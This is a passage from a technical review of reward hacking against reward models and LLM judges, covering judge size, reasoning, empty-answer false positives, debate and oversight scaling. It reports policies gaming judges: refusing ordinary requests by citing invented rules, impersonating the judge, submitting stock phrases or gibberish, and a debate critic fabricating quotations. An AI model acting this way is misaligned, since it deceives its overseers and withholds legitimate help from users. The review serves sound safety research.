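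In this theory, errors on outputs that the policy almost never produces have little effect, at least for a limited time. Shang and colleagues used the theory to weight a reward model's mistakes by their expected harm. The weighted accuracy usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but sometimes it still predicted them poorly.

*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the most favourable recent report on large reward models, trained image and video generators against reward models with 1 billion to 26 billion parameters. Larger reward models led to better images and videos, and their scores still varied widely late in training. Wu, Gao and colleagues interpret this variation as evidence that larger reward models resist exploitation, because a policy that has settled on one high-scoring trick produces uniform outputs with similar scores. But a policy could also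 exploit a reward model in many different ways, so high variance does not rule out exploitation. At 2 billion parameters, scores varied more when the reward model answered a yes-or-no question than when an added output layer produced a number. The judges whose size Raychev and colleagues varied are closer to the yes-or-no design.

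## Language-model judges: size against reasoning and training

A language-model judge can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, unlike a reward model with a numerical output layer. Developers can therefore try to make a judge harder to exploit by enlarging it, letting it reason for longer or changing how they train it. Two studies from 2026 compared these options by training policies against judges of several sizes. Both found benefits from larger judges, but their findings about reasoning seem to conflict.

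### Larger judges and better stories

Raychev and colleagues trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, labelled by a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. At each size, an answer-only judge named the better story immediately, while a thinking judge reasoned first. They then used these judges to train policies with online DPO, in which the policy writes two new stories for each prompt and trains on the judge's choice between them. Because the current policy writes every pair, the judge has to compare stories that look less and less like the human-written ones it was trained on.

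The gold judge then compared stories from different policies, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings. A policy rated D points above another wins a comparison with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), so a policy with a 136-point lead wins about 69% of the time.

Across 16 combinations of policy size, judge size and judge type, each doubling of judge size was associated with a gain of about 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for thinking judges. Each doubling of policy size was associated with a gain of 176 points under answer-only judges and 119 under thinking judges. These figures come from a regression with six coefficients fitted to 16 runs, one per combination, so they describe this experiment and may not predict the effect of another doubling.

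Ratings kept rising when the judge was larger than the policy. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, the five best ratings in each run averaged 1,467 with a 4-billion answer-only judge, 1,513 with an 8-billion one and 1,630 with a 14-billion one. That is about 90 points per doubling, less than the fitted 136, so the gain was probably steeper among the smaller judges. An 8-billion policy with the 4-billion judge reached 1,645, slightly higher than the 4-billion policy with the 14-billion judge. Among thinking judges, the 8-billion one gave a better result than the 14-billion one (1,488 against 1,437).

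This evidence concerns parameter count, since judges of the same type shared a training method. But as in the 2022 gold-model experiment, all the judges came from the same family as the gold judge, and the largest were closest to it in size, which weakens the evidence.

### More accurate judges, worse policies

On a fixed set of human-written stories, thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often than answer-only judges of the same size did. But when the judges were used to train policies, the answer-only judges usually produced the higher-rated policy. The table shows how much higher the best policy trained with an answer-only judge was rated than the best policy trained with a thinking judge.

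| Policy parameters | Judge parameters | Answer-only lead (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
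| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Answer-only judges led in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval excludes zero. The intervals reflect only the limited number of story comparisons, not the variation between training runs with the same settings, which could be larger.

Policies trained with thinking judges also lost more after their peak, 130 points on average by the end of the run, against 60 with answer-only judges. One run shows exploitation clearly. Between steps 320 and 460, a policy's rating from its own thinking judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. (The two scales are separate, so only the directions can be compared.)

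Training seems to have created the thinking judge's disadvantage. With untrained 4-billion-parameter judges, the thinking version produced the better peak, 542 against 476. After training, the answer-only version was ahead by 961 to 803. Raychev and colleagues also saved a thinking judge at several points during its training and used each copy to train a policy. The copy from step 250, which was 79.2% accurate, trained better policies than the copy from step 300, which was 82.3% accurate. They suggest, but did not test, that because its training rewarded only the verdict, a thinking judge may learn reasoning that gives the right verdicts on familiar stories but fails on the policy's new ones.

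The comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the training method also differed. Answer-only judges learned by imitating the gold judge's verdicts, while thinking judges learned by reinforcement learning. The gold judge was itself answer-only, which may have favoured judges of its own type. When a different model with 235 billion parameters compared 80 pairs of stories from the best policies, it preferred the answer-only side 42 times, barely above chance.

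A high gold rating did not guarantee varied writing either. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy began with the same line. Readers who saw more than one would probably object, but a judge that is given two stories at a time cannot detect the repetition.

### When the policy deceives the gold judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that reasoning judges did much better than non-reasoning ones. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored responses to a wide range of instructions on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 of these scores. Non-reasoning judges learned to predict the score directly. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning (distillation) and then went through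 reinforcement learning. The researchers trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against the judges for up to 1,200 steps.

Nearly every policy eventually got close to the maximum score from its own judge. The gold scores depended on both the type and the size of the judge:

| Judge | Parameters | Gold score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning | 1.7 billion | falls very low |
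| Non-reasoning | 4 to 14 billion | also falls, but larger judges generally give a later and higher peak |
| Reasoning | 1.7 billion | higher peak than the non-reasoning judge of this size, then a milder fall |
| Reasoning | 4 and 8 billion | keeps rising to a high level |

Larger non-reasoning judges took longer to exploit but were still exploited, much as in the 2022 experiment with reward models. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters did far better by gold score than a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion. But reasoning did not protect the smallest judge, so a judge seems to need some minimum size for reasoning to help.

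The high gold scores were misleading. They rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies and found that it declined ordinary requests throughout, citing an invented rule against them and adding text that praised its own refusal. The gold judge treated the invented rule as real and gave these outputs high scores. Its instructions already included a warning about responses written to win a high score, and several attempts to strengthen the warning failed.

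The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline. This policy, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 89.6% in creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3, but only 39.1% on harder technical prompts. Another policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts, almost level with o3 on both. It used similar deceptions, including made-up requirements that its own answer met.

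The policy's gold score rose fastest just as the policy became useless to someone who wanted an essay and got a refusal. The usual sign of exploitation, a proxy score rising while the gold score falls, did not appear because the policy was exploiting both judges. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning judges can raise a gold score, but it gives no evidence that they make policies more useful. It also doesn't show which type of judge did less harm, since no people rated the outputs.

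### What the reasoning judges had learned

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out what caused the high gold scores. The table shows agreement with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 8 billion, distilled, about 980 tokens of reasoning | 89.3 | high |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, distilled, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | lower on average |
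| Reasoning, 8 billion, distilled, about 43 tokens | 79.9 | lower still, with more exploitation |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | rise, then fall |
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion | 87.8 | rise, then fall |
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion, with the gold judge's criteria for each request | 89.7 | rise, then fall |

The successful judges had all learned from the gold judge's reasoning and wrote at length. Agreement doesn't explain the results, because the judge with the highest agreement in the table still failed. Reasoning alone doesn't explain them either, since the judge that learned to reason only through reinforcement learning also failed. An untrained reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters brought little improvement.

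By imitating the gold judge's reasoning, the small judge probably learned its mistakes too. If both judges weigh an invented rule the same way, a policy that learns to deceive one will also deceive the other. A non-reasoning judge probably makes more errors that the gold judge doesn't share, so the gold score falls when the policy exploits them. On this account, distillation made the small judge a better copy of the gold judge, which is useful only to the extent that the gold judge is reliable.

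### Why the two studies disagree

The two experiments differed in almost every part of their design:

| | Story experiment | Instruction experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Gold judge | 32 billion parameters, answer-only, trained on Reddit votes | 120 billion parameters, reasoning, general-purpose |
| Judge's output | the better of two stories | mainly a score from 0 to 9 |
| Training of reasoning judges | reinforcement learning on verdicts | imitation of gold reasoning, then reinforcement learning |
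| Policy training | online DPO, about 460 steps | GRPO, up to 1,200 steps |
| Penalty for leaving the starting policy | yes | no, by default |

Differences in how the reasoning judges were trained explain much of the disagreement. The thinking judges in the story experiment had no gold reasoning to imitate, because their gold judge wrote none. They most resemble the judges that Liu and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning alone, which policies also exploited. Raychev and colleagues did try teaching a 4-billion-parameter judge to imitate the reasoning of a larger Qwen3 model, but it reached only 64.7% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for reinforcement learning.

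In both experiments, the judges that did best were the most similar to the gold judge. Answer-only judges did best in one, where the gold judge was also answer-only, and judges with distilled reasoning did best in the other, where the gold judge was the model whose reasoning they had copied. Raychev and colleagues mention this similarity as a possible source of their own result. Rescoring the stories with a reasoning gold judge would test that explanation, and human ratings of both sets of outputs would be a better test.

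The results for non-reasoning judges are harder to reconcile, since these judges held up fairly well with stories but failed badly with general instructions. The difference probably comes from the task or the length of training. The instruction policies trained for more than twice as many steps, so the story policies may have stopped before they found the worst flaws in their judges. The form of the verdict is probably not the reason, because a non-reasoning judge that compared pairs also failed in the instruction experiment. The penalty is also an unlikely reason, because adding one at four strengths did not stop the exploitation in the instruction experiment, and the weakest penalty gave the highest gold ratings in the story experiment.

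### False positives when the judge has the answer

Experimenters can avoid relying on a gold judge by using questions with known answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that are given a question, a reference answer and a response, and decide whether the response matches the reference. In one training run with a 72-billion-parameter judge, the policy stopped answering questions, and about 94% of its outputs were a single stock phrase for introducing a solution, with no solution after it. The judge accepted about 90% of these outputs, even though grading with a reference should be much easier than grading without one.

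They then gave many judges ten such responses, each consisting of punctuation, blank space or a stock opening. None contained an answer, so every acceptance was a false positive. In the Qwen2.5 family, the false-positive rate rose, fell and then rose again as model size increased. The last column shows agreement with GPT-4o on real responses, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

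| Parameters | False-positive rate | Agreement on real responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | lowest | 0.10 |
| 1.5 and 3 billion | much higher | 0.83 and 0.81 |
| 7 and 14 billion | low again (12.6% at 7 billion) | 0.85 and 0.92 |
| 32 and 72 billion | high again (66.8% at 72 billion) | 0.90 and 0.89 |

The smallest judge rejected the empty responses but could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, so it would be useless for training. Between 14 billion and 72 billion parameters, false positives rose sharply while agreement on real responses barely changed, so an accuracy test on ordinary responses would not have revealed the increase.

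Zhao and colleagues propose a different behaviour for each range of sizes. The smallest model may compare texts literally and reject any response that looks different from the reference. Models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters may detect loose similarities but be unable to check them, so they accept too many responses. Models with 7 or 14 billion parameters can make the comparison properly. The largest models may solve the problem themselves and compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response. They would then accept any response when the reference is correct.

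To test the last part of this explanation, they removed the question from the prompt so that the judge had nothing to solve. The 72-billion-parameter model's false-positive rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school mathematics and from 78.7% to 2.8% on harder competition problems. The rates with the question included also fit the explanation. They were highest on the easiest mathematics and lowest, at 54%, on olympiad-level problems that the model would often fail to solve. But on a set of general reasoning questions, removing the question only reduced the rate from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the large model must have had some other weakness there.

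*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on judges, concludes more broadly from such self-solving that more capable judges tend to be less robust. The Qwen2.5 results are less regular than that, and other model families don't clearly follow the pattern. Llama 3 judges accepted 76.9% of empty responses at 8 billion parameters and 80.6% at 70 billion. OpenAI's o1, one of the most capable judges tested, accepted only 6.0%.

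Letting judges reason had mixed effects. Zhao and colleagues asked each judge for five reasoned verdicts and took the majority. This lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's false-positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%. On school mathematics, the smaller model's rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. Reasoning usually reduced false positives for Llama judges, although the larger one produced more of them on school mathematics.

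Training made a bigger and more consistent difference. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on 160,000 graded responses cut its false-positive rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding 20,000 opening sentences, each cut off before any solution and labelled as wrong, reduced the rate to 0.1%. None of the ten test responses appeared in this data. The judge's agreement with GPT-4o on real responses was 0.91, slightly higher than the untrained 72-billion-parameter model's.

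### A verifier that became more accurate and easier to exploit

Fine-tuning can also make a judge easier to exploit. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on mathematics problems and checked its answers in two stages. A rule-based program first compared each answer with the reference. It almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected many correct ones written in an unusual form, so a judge with 1.5 billion parameters rechecked the rejected answers.

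Fine-tuning this judge on about 20,000 of its own written judgments that had reached the same verdict as GPT-4o improved it without changing its parameter count. On the difficult cases that the program had rejected, the judge accepted 62% of correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of its acceptances were right, up from 68%.

In policy training, the original judge worked better:

| Check used in training | Policy's best average score on mathematics tests |
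|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0 |
| Rules and original judge | 57.3 |
| Rules and fine-tuned judge | 55.6 |

With the fine-tuned judge, the reward jumped after about 450 steps, while the reward according to GPT-4o fell steeply. The policy had started to submit single symbols or long strings of gibberish. The same thing happened with science questions. The policy's best score on a graduate-level test was 35.9, slightly below its score before training and well below the 41.4 it reached with rules only.

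Huang and colleagues then tested judges on 13 kinds of fake answer, from meaningless symbols to statements that the answer was correct. The average success rate of these attacks rose from 12.3% to 18.8% after fine-tuning. Part of the increase may come from the prompt, because the fine-tuned judge saw the original question and the untuned judges usually did not.

The prompt may also explain why size had a different effect here than in the earlier tests of empty responses. Attacks on general-purpose Qwen2.5 judges succeeded 6.2% of the time at 1.5 billion parameters, 3.7% at 7 billion, 2.2% at 14 billion, 2.6% at 32 billion and 1.2% at 72 billion. In the earlier tests, false positives for mostly the same models rose sharply at the largest sizes. A large judge that doesn't see the question can't solve it, which would remove the suspected cause of those false positives. The attacks also differed,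 so the comparison is not exact.

Specialized training could outweigh a large difference in size. Attacks succeeded 12.0% of the time against a version of the 72-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics, twice the rate for the general-purpose model with 1.5 billion parameters. The most robust judges were xVerify models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned to give a verdict without reasoning. Attacks on them succeeded 0.1% and 0.4% of the time. When the 3-billion-parameter model served as the second check in policy training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o for 550 steps.

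Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a fake answer more opportunity to influence the judge before the verdict. This fits the finding that the judges Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned to answer only yes or no were also very robust. But leaving out the reasoning isn't enough to protect a judge, since the untrained 72-billion-parameter judge also gave direct verdicts and accepted two-thirds of the empty responses.

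Attack tests do not show which flaws a policy will find. The original 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted meaningless symbols 23.6% of the time in the tests, yet the policy never exploited this flaw in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to do so. If they are right, a judge's safety depends partly on the policy it scores. Wang tested this possibility directly.

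## Weak in itself or weaker than the policy?

A judge may be easy to exploit because of its own errors or because the policy is more capable than it is. Wang calls these explanations the judge account and the gap account. If a developer keeps an old judge while moving to a stronger policy, the judge account implies that the judge should be about as safe as before, while the gap account implies that it becomes easier to exploit. Both accounts concern ability at the task, although experiments often use parameter count as a stand-in.

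### The reasoning behind each account

On the judge account, a policy can exploit an error without understanding it, because training reinforces whatever scores well. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* notes that an overseer's adversary may be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights). *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) similarly describes a policy as maximizing the reward that its developers' verifiers, reward models and monitors jointly produce, and attributes exploitation to flaws in those components. If this is right, a policy can exploit a judge more capable than itself, as long as some of the policy's samples hit a flaw.

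The gap account has roots in an argument by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, that an overseer should be at least as capable as the system it evaluates and should know what that system knows. Let U be the true value of an output and B the overseer's best estimate of it. If the overseer knows everything the policy knows, then

E[B | what the policy knows] = E[U | what the policy knows].

When the policy cannot predict the direction of the overseer's mistakes, aiming for a high score is the same as aiming for a high value. This is no longer true when the policy has information the overseer lacks. Suppose an original picture is worth 10 and a copy is worth 0, and the policy has copied an obscure painting. An overseer that assigns a 90% chance that the picture is original scores it 9, although the policy's information shows that it is worth 0.

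An overseer can be more capable than an agent in general and still lack the knowledge to judge its output. Arbital's online article *Informed oversight* points out that a weak agent, while choosing its output, may think of something that a smarter overseer never considers. One of its examples is a partial solution to a Sudoku puzzle, which is valuable only if it fits a complete solution. An agent that has already solved the puzzle knows whether its partial solution fits, but the overseer may have to solve the puzzle to find out. Christiano's argument is therefore about knowledge of a particular output, which parameter counts and test scores measure only roughly.

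### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, turn the gap account into a quantitative model. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it. Each player has an Elo rating for its role, and the difference between the ratings determines the overseer's chance of winning, by the same formula as in the story experiment.

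A player's rating depends on its general ability, which Engels and colleagues took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. The rating is flat below the minimum ability needed to play, rises in a straight line above that, and levels off once more ability no longer helps. In the rising part, let g_O and g_P be the general abilities of the overseer and the opponent, and let m_O and m_P be the slopes of their lines. The difference between their ratings is then

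a constant + m_O·g_O − m_P·g_P.

If the slopes are equal, only the gap g_O − g_P matters, as on the gap account. If the opponent's slope is zero, only the overseer's ability matters, as on the judge account. Suppose the players are evenly matched and both gain 200 points of general ability. With equal slopes, the overseer still wins 50% of the time. If the overseer's slope is 1 and the opponent's is 0, the overseer wins 76% of the time, and with the slopes reversed it wins 24%.

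Engels and colleagues measured these slopes by having many language models play each other in four games. They also estimated the overseer's chance of success against an opponent 400 points higher in general ability. The estimates assume a chain of oversight in which each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, with the best number of steps.

| Game | Overseer's rating as ability rises | Opponent's rating as ability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
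|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia (find the hidden killer) | rises faster | rises | 13.5% |
| Debate (judge two opposing arguments) | rises | flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code (find a hidden flaw in a program) | nearly flat | rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames (stop a simulated AI from escaping) | rises | mostly flat | 9.4% |

The debate figure is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In two of the four games, though, the opponent's ability made little difference, which is closer to the judge account. Even in Backdoor Code, more capable opponents won more often because more of their altered programs worked, not because they hid flaws better. The right account may therefore depend on the task.

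The games also differ from reinforcement learning against a judge because Engels and colleagues prompted the opponents to deceive rather than training them to. In reinforcement learning, a policy gets thousands of attempts at the same judge and training reinforces whatever works, which could make up for a lack of ability.

### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang tested the two accounts in training. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, which initially solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out grade-school mathematics problems. Eight judges with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters scored the policies in 12 pairings, each run two to four times. Training used GRPO without a KL penalty for 150 to 250 steps.

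With a single policy, it is hard to tell whether exploitation depends on the judge's own ability or on its lead over the policy, because a better judge also has a larger lead. Wang therefore used a crossed design, which pairs policies of different ability with some of the same judges, so that in some comparisons the better judge has the smaller lead.

Wang measured a judge's quality by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Wang measured AUC on the policy's own answers before training and defined the gap as

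gap = logit(AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(p) = log( p/(1 − p) ).

Exploitation is h, defined earlier, which Wang calls the fooled fraction. It is the share of the judge's room for further false positives that training has used up. The depth of exploitation is the average of h over steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | AUC, 0.5-billion policy | Depth, 0.5-billion policy | AUC, 1.5-billion policy | Depth, 1.5-billion policy |
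|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | – | – | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.84 | 0.67 | – | – |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.76 | 0.99 | – | – |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.83 | 0.85 | – | – |

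The clearest evidence against the gap account comes from two pairings that Wang chose in advance. The 3-billion Qwen2.5 judge had a gap of 2.40 over the smaller policy, while the 7-billion judge had a gap of 1.49 over the larger policy. On the gap account, the 3-billion judge should have lasted at least as long, but its fooled fraction reached one half after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the 7-billion judge. In a second comparison, also chosen in advance, the judge with the larger gap again failed sooner, after 19 steps rather than 37.

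The figure of 3.5 depends on the threshold of one half, which is just above the level where the 7-billion-parameter judge's fooled fraction settled. Small fluctuations could therefore greatly change when a run crossed it, and one of the four runs never did. At a threshold of 0.3, which Wang added after seeing the results, the judge with the larger gap reached the threshold 2.6 times sooner. The policy paired with it had also moved less by then, 5 to 7 nats compared with 13 to 16 in the two runs of the other pairing where Wang measured this.

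A simpler test is to compare the two policies under the same judge. The gap account predicts that the larger policy will exploit each judge sooner, because the judge's lead over it is smaller. But at the 0.3 threshold, the larger policy was slower with three of the four judges that scored both policies. With the fourth, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, the larger policy took 45 steps and the smaller one took 49, which is no clear difference.

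Across all 12 pairings, the depth of exploitation had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so exploitation tended to be shallower when the judge discriminated better. Depth was more weakly correlated with the gap, at −0.30, and that interval includes zero. The pace of exploitation was not clearly correlated with either AUC or the gap.

Even so, 12 pairings cannot show which account is right. The interval for the difference between the two depth correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00. With only two policies, the gap is the logit of AUC minus one of two constants, so the two measures largely move together. The pairings also share judges and policies, so the true uncertainty is larger than the intervals indicate. A judge's quality also depends partly on the policy. All four judges that scored both policies had a lower AUC on the larger one's answers,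 perhaps because its mistakes were more plausible.

Within the Qwen2.5, Llama and OLMo-2 families, the larger judge was always exploited less deeply, although the Llama and OLMo-2 comparisons also involve different releases. Parameter count did not predict depth across families. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, depth ranged from 0.37 for Qwen2.5 to 0.85 for OLMo-2. AUC doesn't fully explain such differences either. The 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge had the same AUC on the smaller policy's answers, but depth was 0.67 for the Llama judge and 0.82 for the Qwen2.5 judge.

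Training did more harm when the judge was weaker. After 150 steps with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, the smaller policy still solved 33% of the held-out problems, compared with 9% with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge and 2% with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 judge. No pairing's average accuracy rose by more than four percentage points. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy gained five points but the smaller one still showed no clear gain, so the judges were not necessarily the reason it failed to improve.

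The answers that fooled the judges were mostly ordinary mistakes. Wang examined 220 of them and found that 127 set up the problem wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. A policy can make any of these errors without being more capable than its judge. Some of the judges' flaws were specific to one judge. Wrong answers that had fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge rarely fooled a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge, though answers that had fooled the larger Qwen2.5 judges sometimes did.

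The gap account is most worrying when the judge is weaker than the policy, but only one judge in these results, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, was smaller than its policy. That judge's fooled fraction took about 30 steps to reach one half, longer than the 21 steps for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge with a similar AUC. But the smaller judge solved 58.5% of the problems, almost as many as the policy's 61%, and it came from a different model family. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about judges much less capable than the policies they score.

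### Weakening a judge without shrinking it

A Google DeepMind experiment comes closer to that case. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on hard competition-style mathematics. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its solutions without access to the right answers. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems, and the policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

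When the policy was trained on the judge's verdicts alone, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. It learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained this commentary by 30% of the way through training. It also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

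Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than 50 words. The model stayed the same, so only its ability to judge changed. The policy exploited the weakened judge faster, so a judge's ability can affect how easily a policy exploits it even when the judge's size is fixed.

This result fits both accounts, because weakening the judge makes it err more and also widens the policy's lead. Kenton and colleagues say reward hacking worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy, but they did not train a policy that stayed weaker than its judge. The lead also didn't have to be large, since at its peak the policy solved only about six percentage points more of the problems than the judge could.

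Their remedy is debate, in which the policy also plays a critic that reads each solution and argues against it to help the judge. If the judge's votes give the solution a reward of r, the critic receives 1 − r. As the policy gets better at mathematics, it should also get better at finding mistakes as the critic, and so give the judge more help. With the standard judge, debate raised peak accuracy to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with debate but fell without it.

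One critique helped the weakened judge, and a second round, in which the policy answered the critique, helped further. With both rounds, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the standard judge with a single critique. The second round did not help the standard judge, whose verdicts were already reliable.

However, a debate adds a critic that can also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but also left less room to explain subtle errors. Against the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the policy had misread the question. The policy's accuracy still held up better with debate, so debate can reduce exploitation by the policy even when the critic learns to exploit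 the judge.

### More capable policies against a fixed objective

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied what happens when a policy becomes much more capable while its objective stays the same, which neither of the experiments above shows. Using older reinforcement learning systems, they wrote nine flawed reward formulas for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to an epidemic, giving insulin and playing a video game. For each formula, they trained policies whose parameter counts differed by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

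In five of the nine cases, larger policies earned more proxy reward but less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size. In one traffic task, for example, cars join a motorway from a side road. The true reward favours short journeys, but the proxy favours high average speed. Small policies learned to merge smoothly. Larger ones stopped the cars they controlled from joining, which kept motorway traffic fast but left those cars stuck on the side road.

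A flaw in an objective can thus do no harm until a policy is able to exploit it. This counts against a strict judge account, because the reward formulas did not change. It also makes testing with a small policy unreliable, since the true reward may drop without warning as the policy grows. The proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, so checking their correlation would not have revealed the problem either. Other kinds of capability mattered besides parameter count. When Pan and colleagues let a traffic policy of fixed size control its cars more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell.

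In the other four cases, greater capability did not lower the true reward. One formula for the video game rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger policies flew better and survived longer, which also raised the game score that Pan and colleagues used as the true reward. Greater capability can help a policy do what the designers want as well as exploit flaws in the reward.

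Later evidence from language models is mixed. In the 2022 gold-model experiment, a policy five times as large exploited its reward models no more than the smaller one did, and Wang's two small policies showed no consistent difference. However, each experiment compared only two sizes, which can easily fall on the same side of a threshold. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that earlier systems came across exploits by accident, while the most capable recent models often reason about how developers evaluate them and deliberately take several steps to get a high reward. A policy that can do this doesn't have to wait for a random sample to hit a flaw, so being more capable than the judge could matter much more than it did for Wang's policies. The report doesn't vary the ability of policy and judge separately, so it doesn't measure the effect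 of the gap between them.

### Small verifiers trained against larger provers

Most of these judges stayed fixed while the policy improved. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead kept retraining a small judge (the verifier) as a larger policy (the prover) learned to convince it. Both models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and worked on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers.

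Training alternated between the two models. In each round, the verifier learned to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions written by the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trained against the new verifier in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earned a high reward for solutions that were correct and convincing, and in the sneaky role, for solutions that were incorrect and convincing. Any solution that was correct or incorrect as the role required earned more than any that wasn't, no matter how convincing either was.

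Kirchner and colleagues aimed for completeness, meaning that the helpful prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them, and soundness, meaning that no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept an incorrect solution. They did not expect to achieve either perfectly, but over successive rounds the verifier became harder to fool, including by attacks unlike those in its training. The sneaky prover's mistakes also became subtler. As training went on, people with limited time to check solutions judged the helpful prover's work more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately.

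The verifier remained smaller than the prover, so a judge can become more robust without becoming as large as the model it judges. This somewhat supports the judge account, but the method also changed the policy by rewarding it for solutions that a weaker model could check. It also relied on known answers, which developers lack when they most need a judge.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports that the prover trained to write checkable solutions reached about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. The 2026 paper proposes to avoid it by splitting the prover into a solver trained only for correctness and a translator that rewrites the solver's answer in a form the weaker verifier can check. It proves that, at equilibrium in this game, the translator's output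 is checkable and faithful to the solver's answer.

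## Do simple objective models fail more predictably?

A simple objective model might be worth using even if policies exploit it easily, as long as its designers can tell in advance what the policies will do. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A simple model's score depends on only a few features of an output.
2. Designers can list those features and check how each one affects the score.
3. A policy can raise the score only by changing those features.
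4. Designers can therefore foresee the exploits and block them.

The straight-line model of detail fits this argument well. Its score rises with detail without limit, so we can predict that a policy will exploit it by adding too much. The smooth gold-score curves from the 2022 experiment predicted only how far quality would fall, not which exploit the policy would use, and they did so for large reward models as well as small ones.

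### Readable models and small networks

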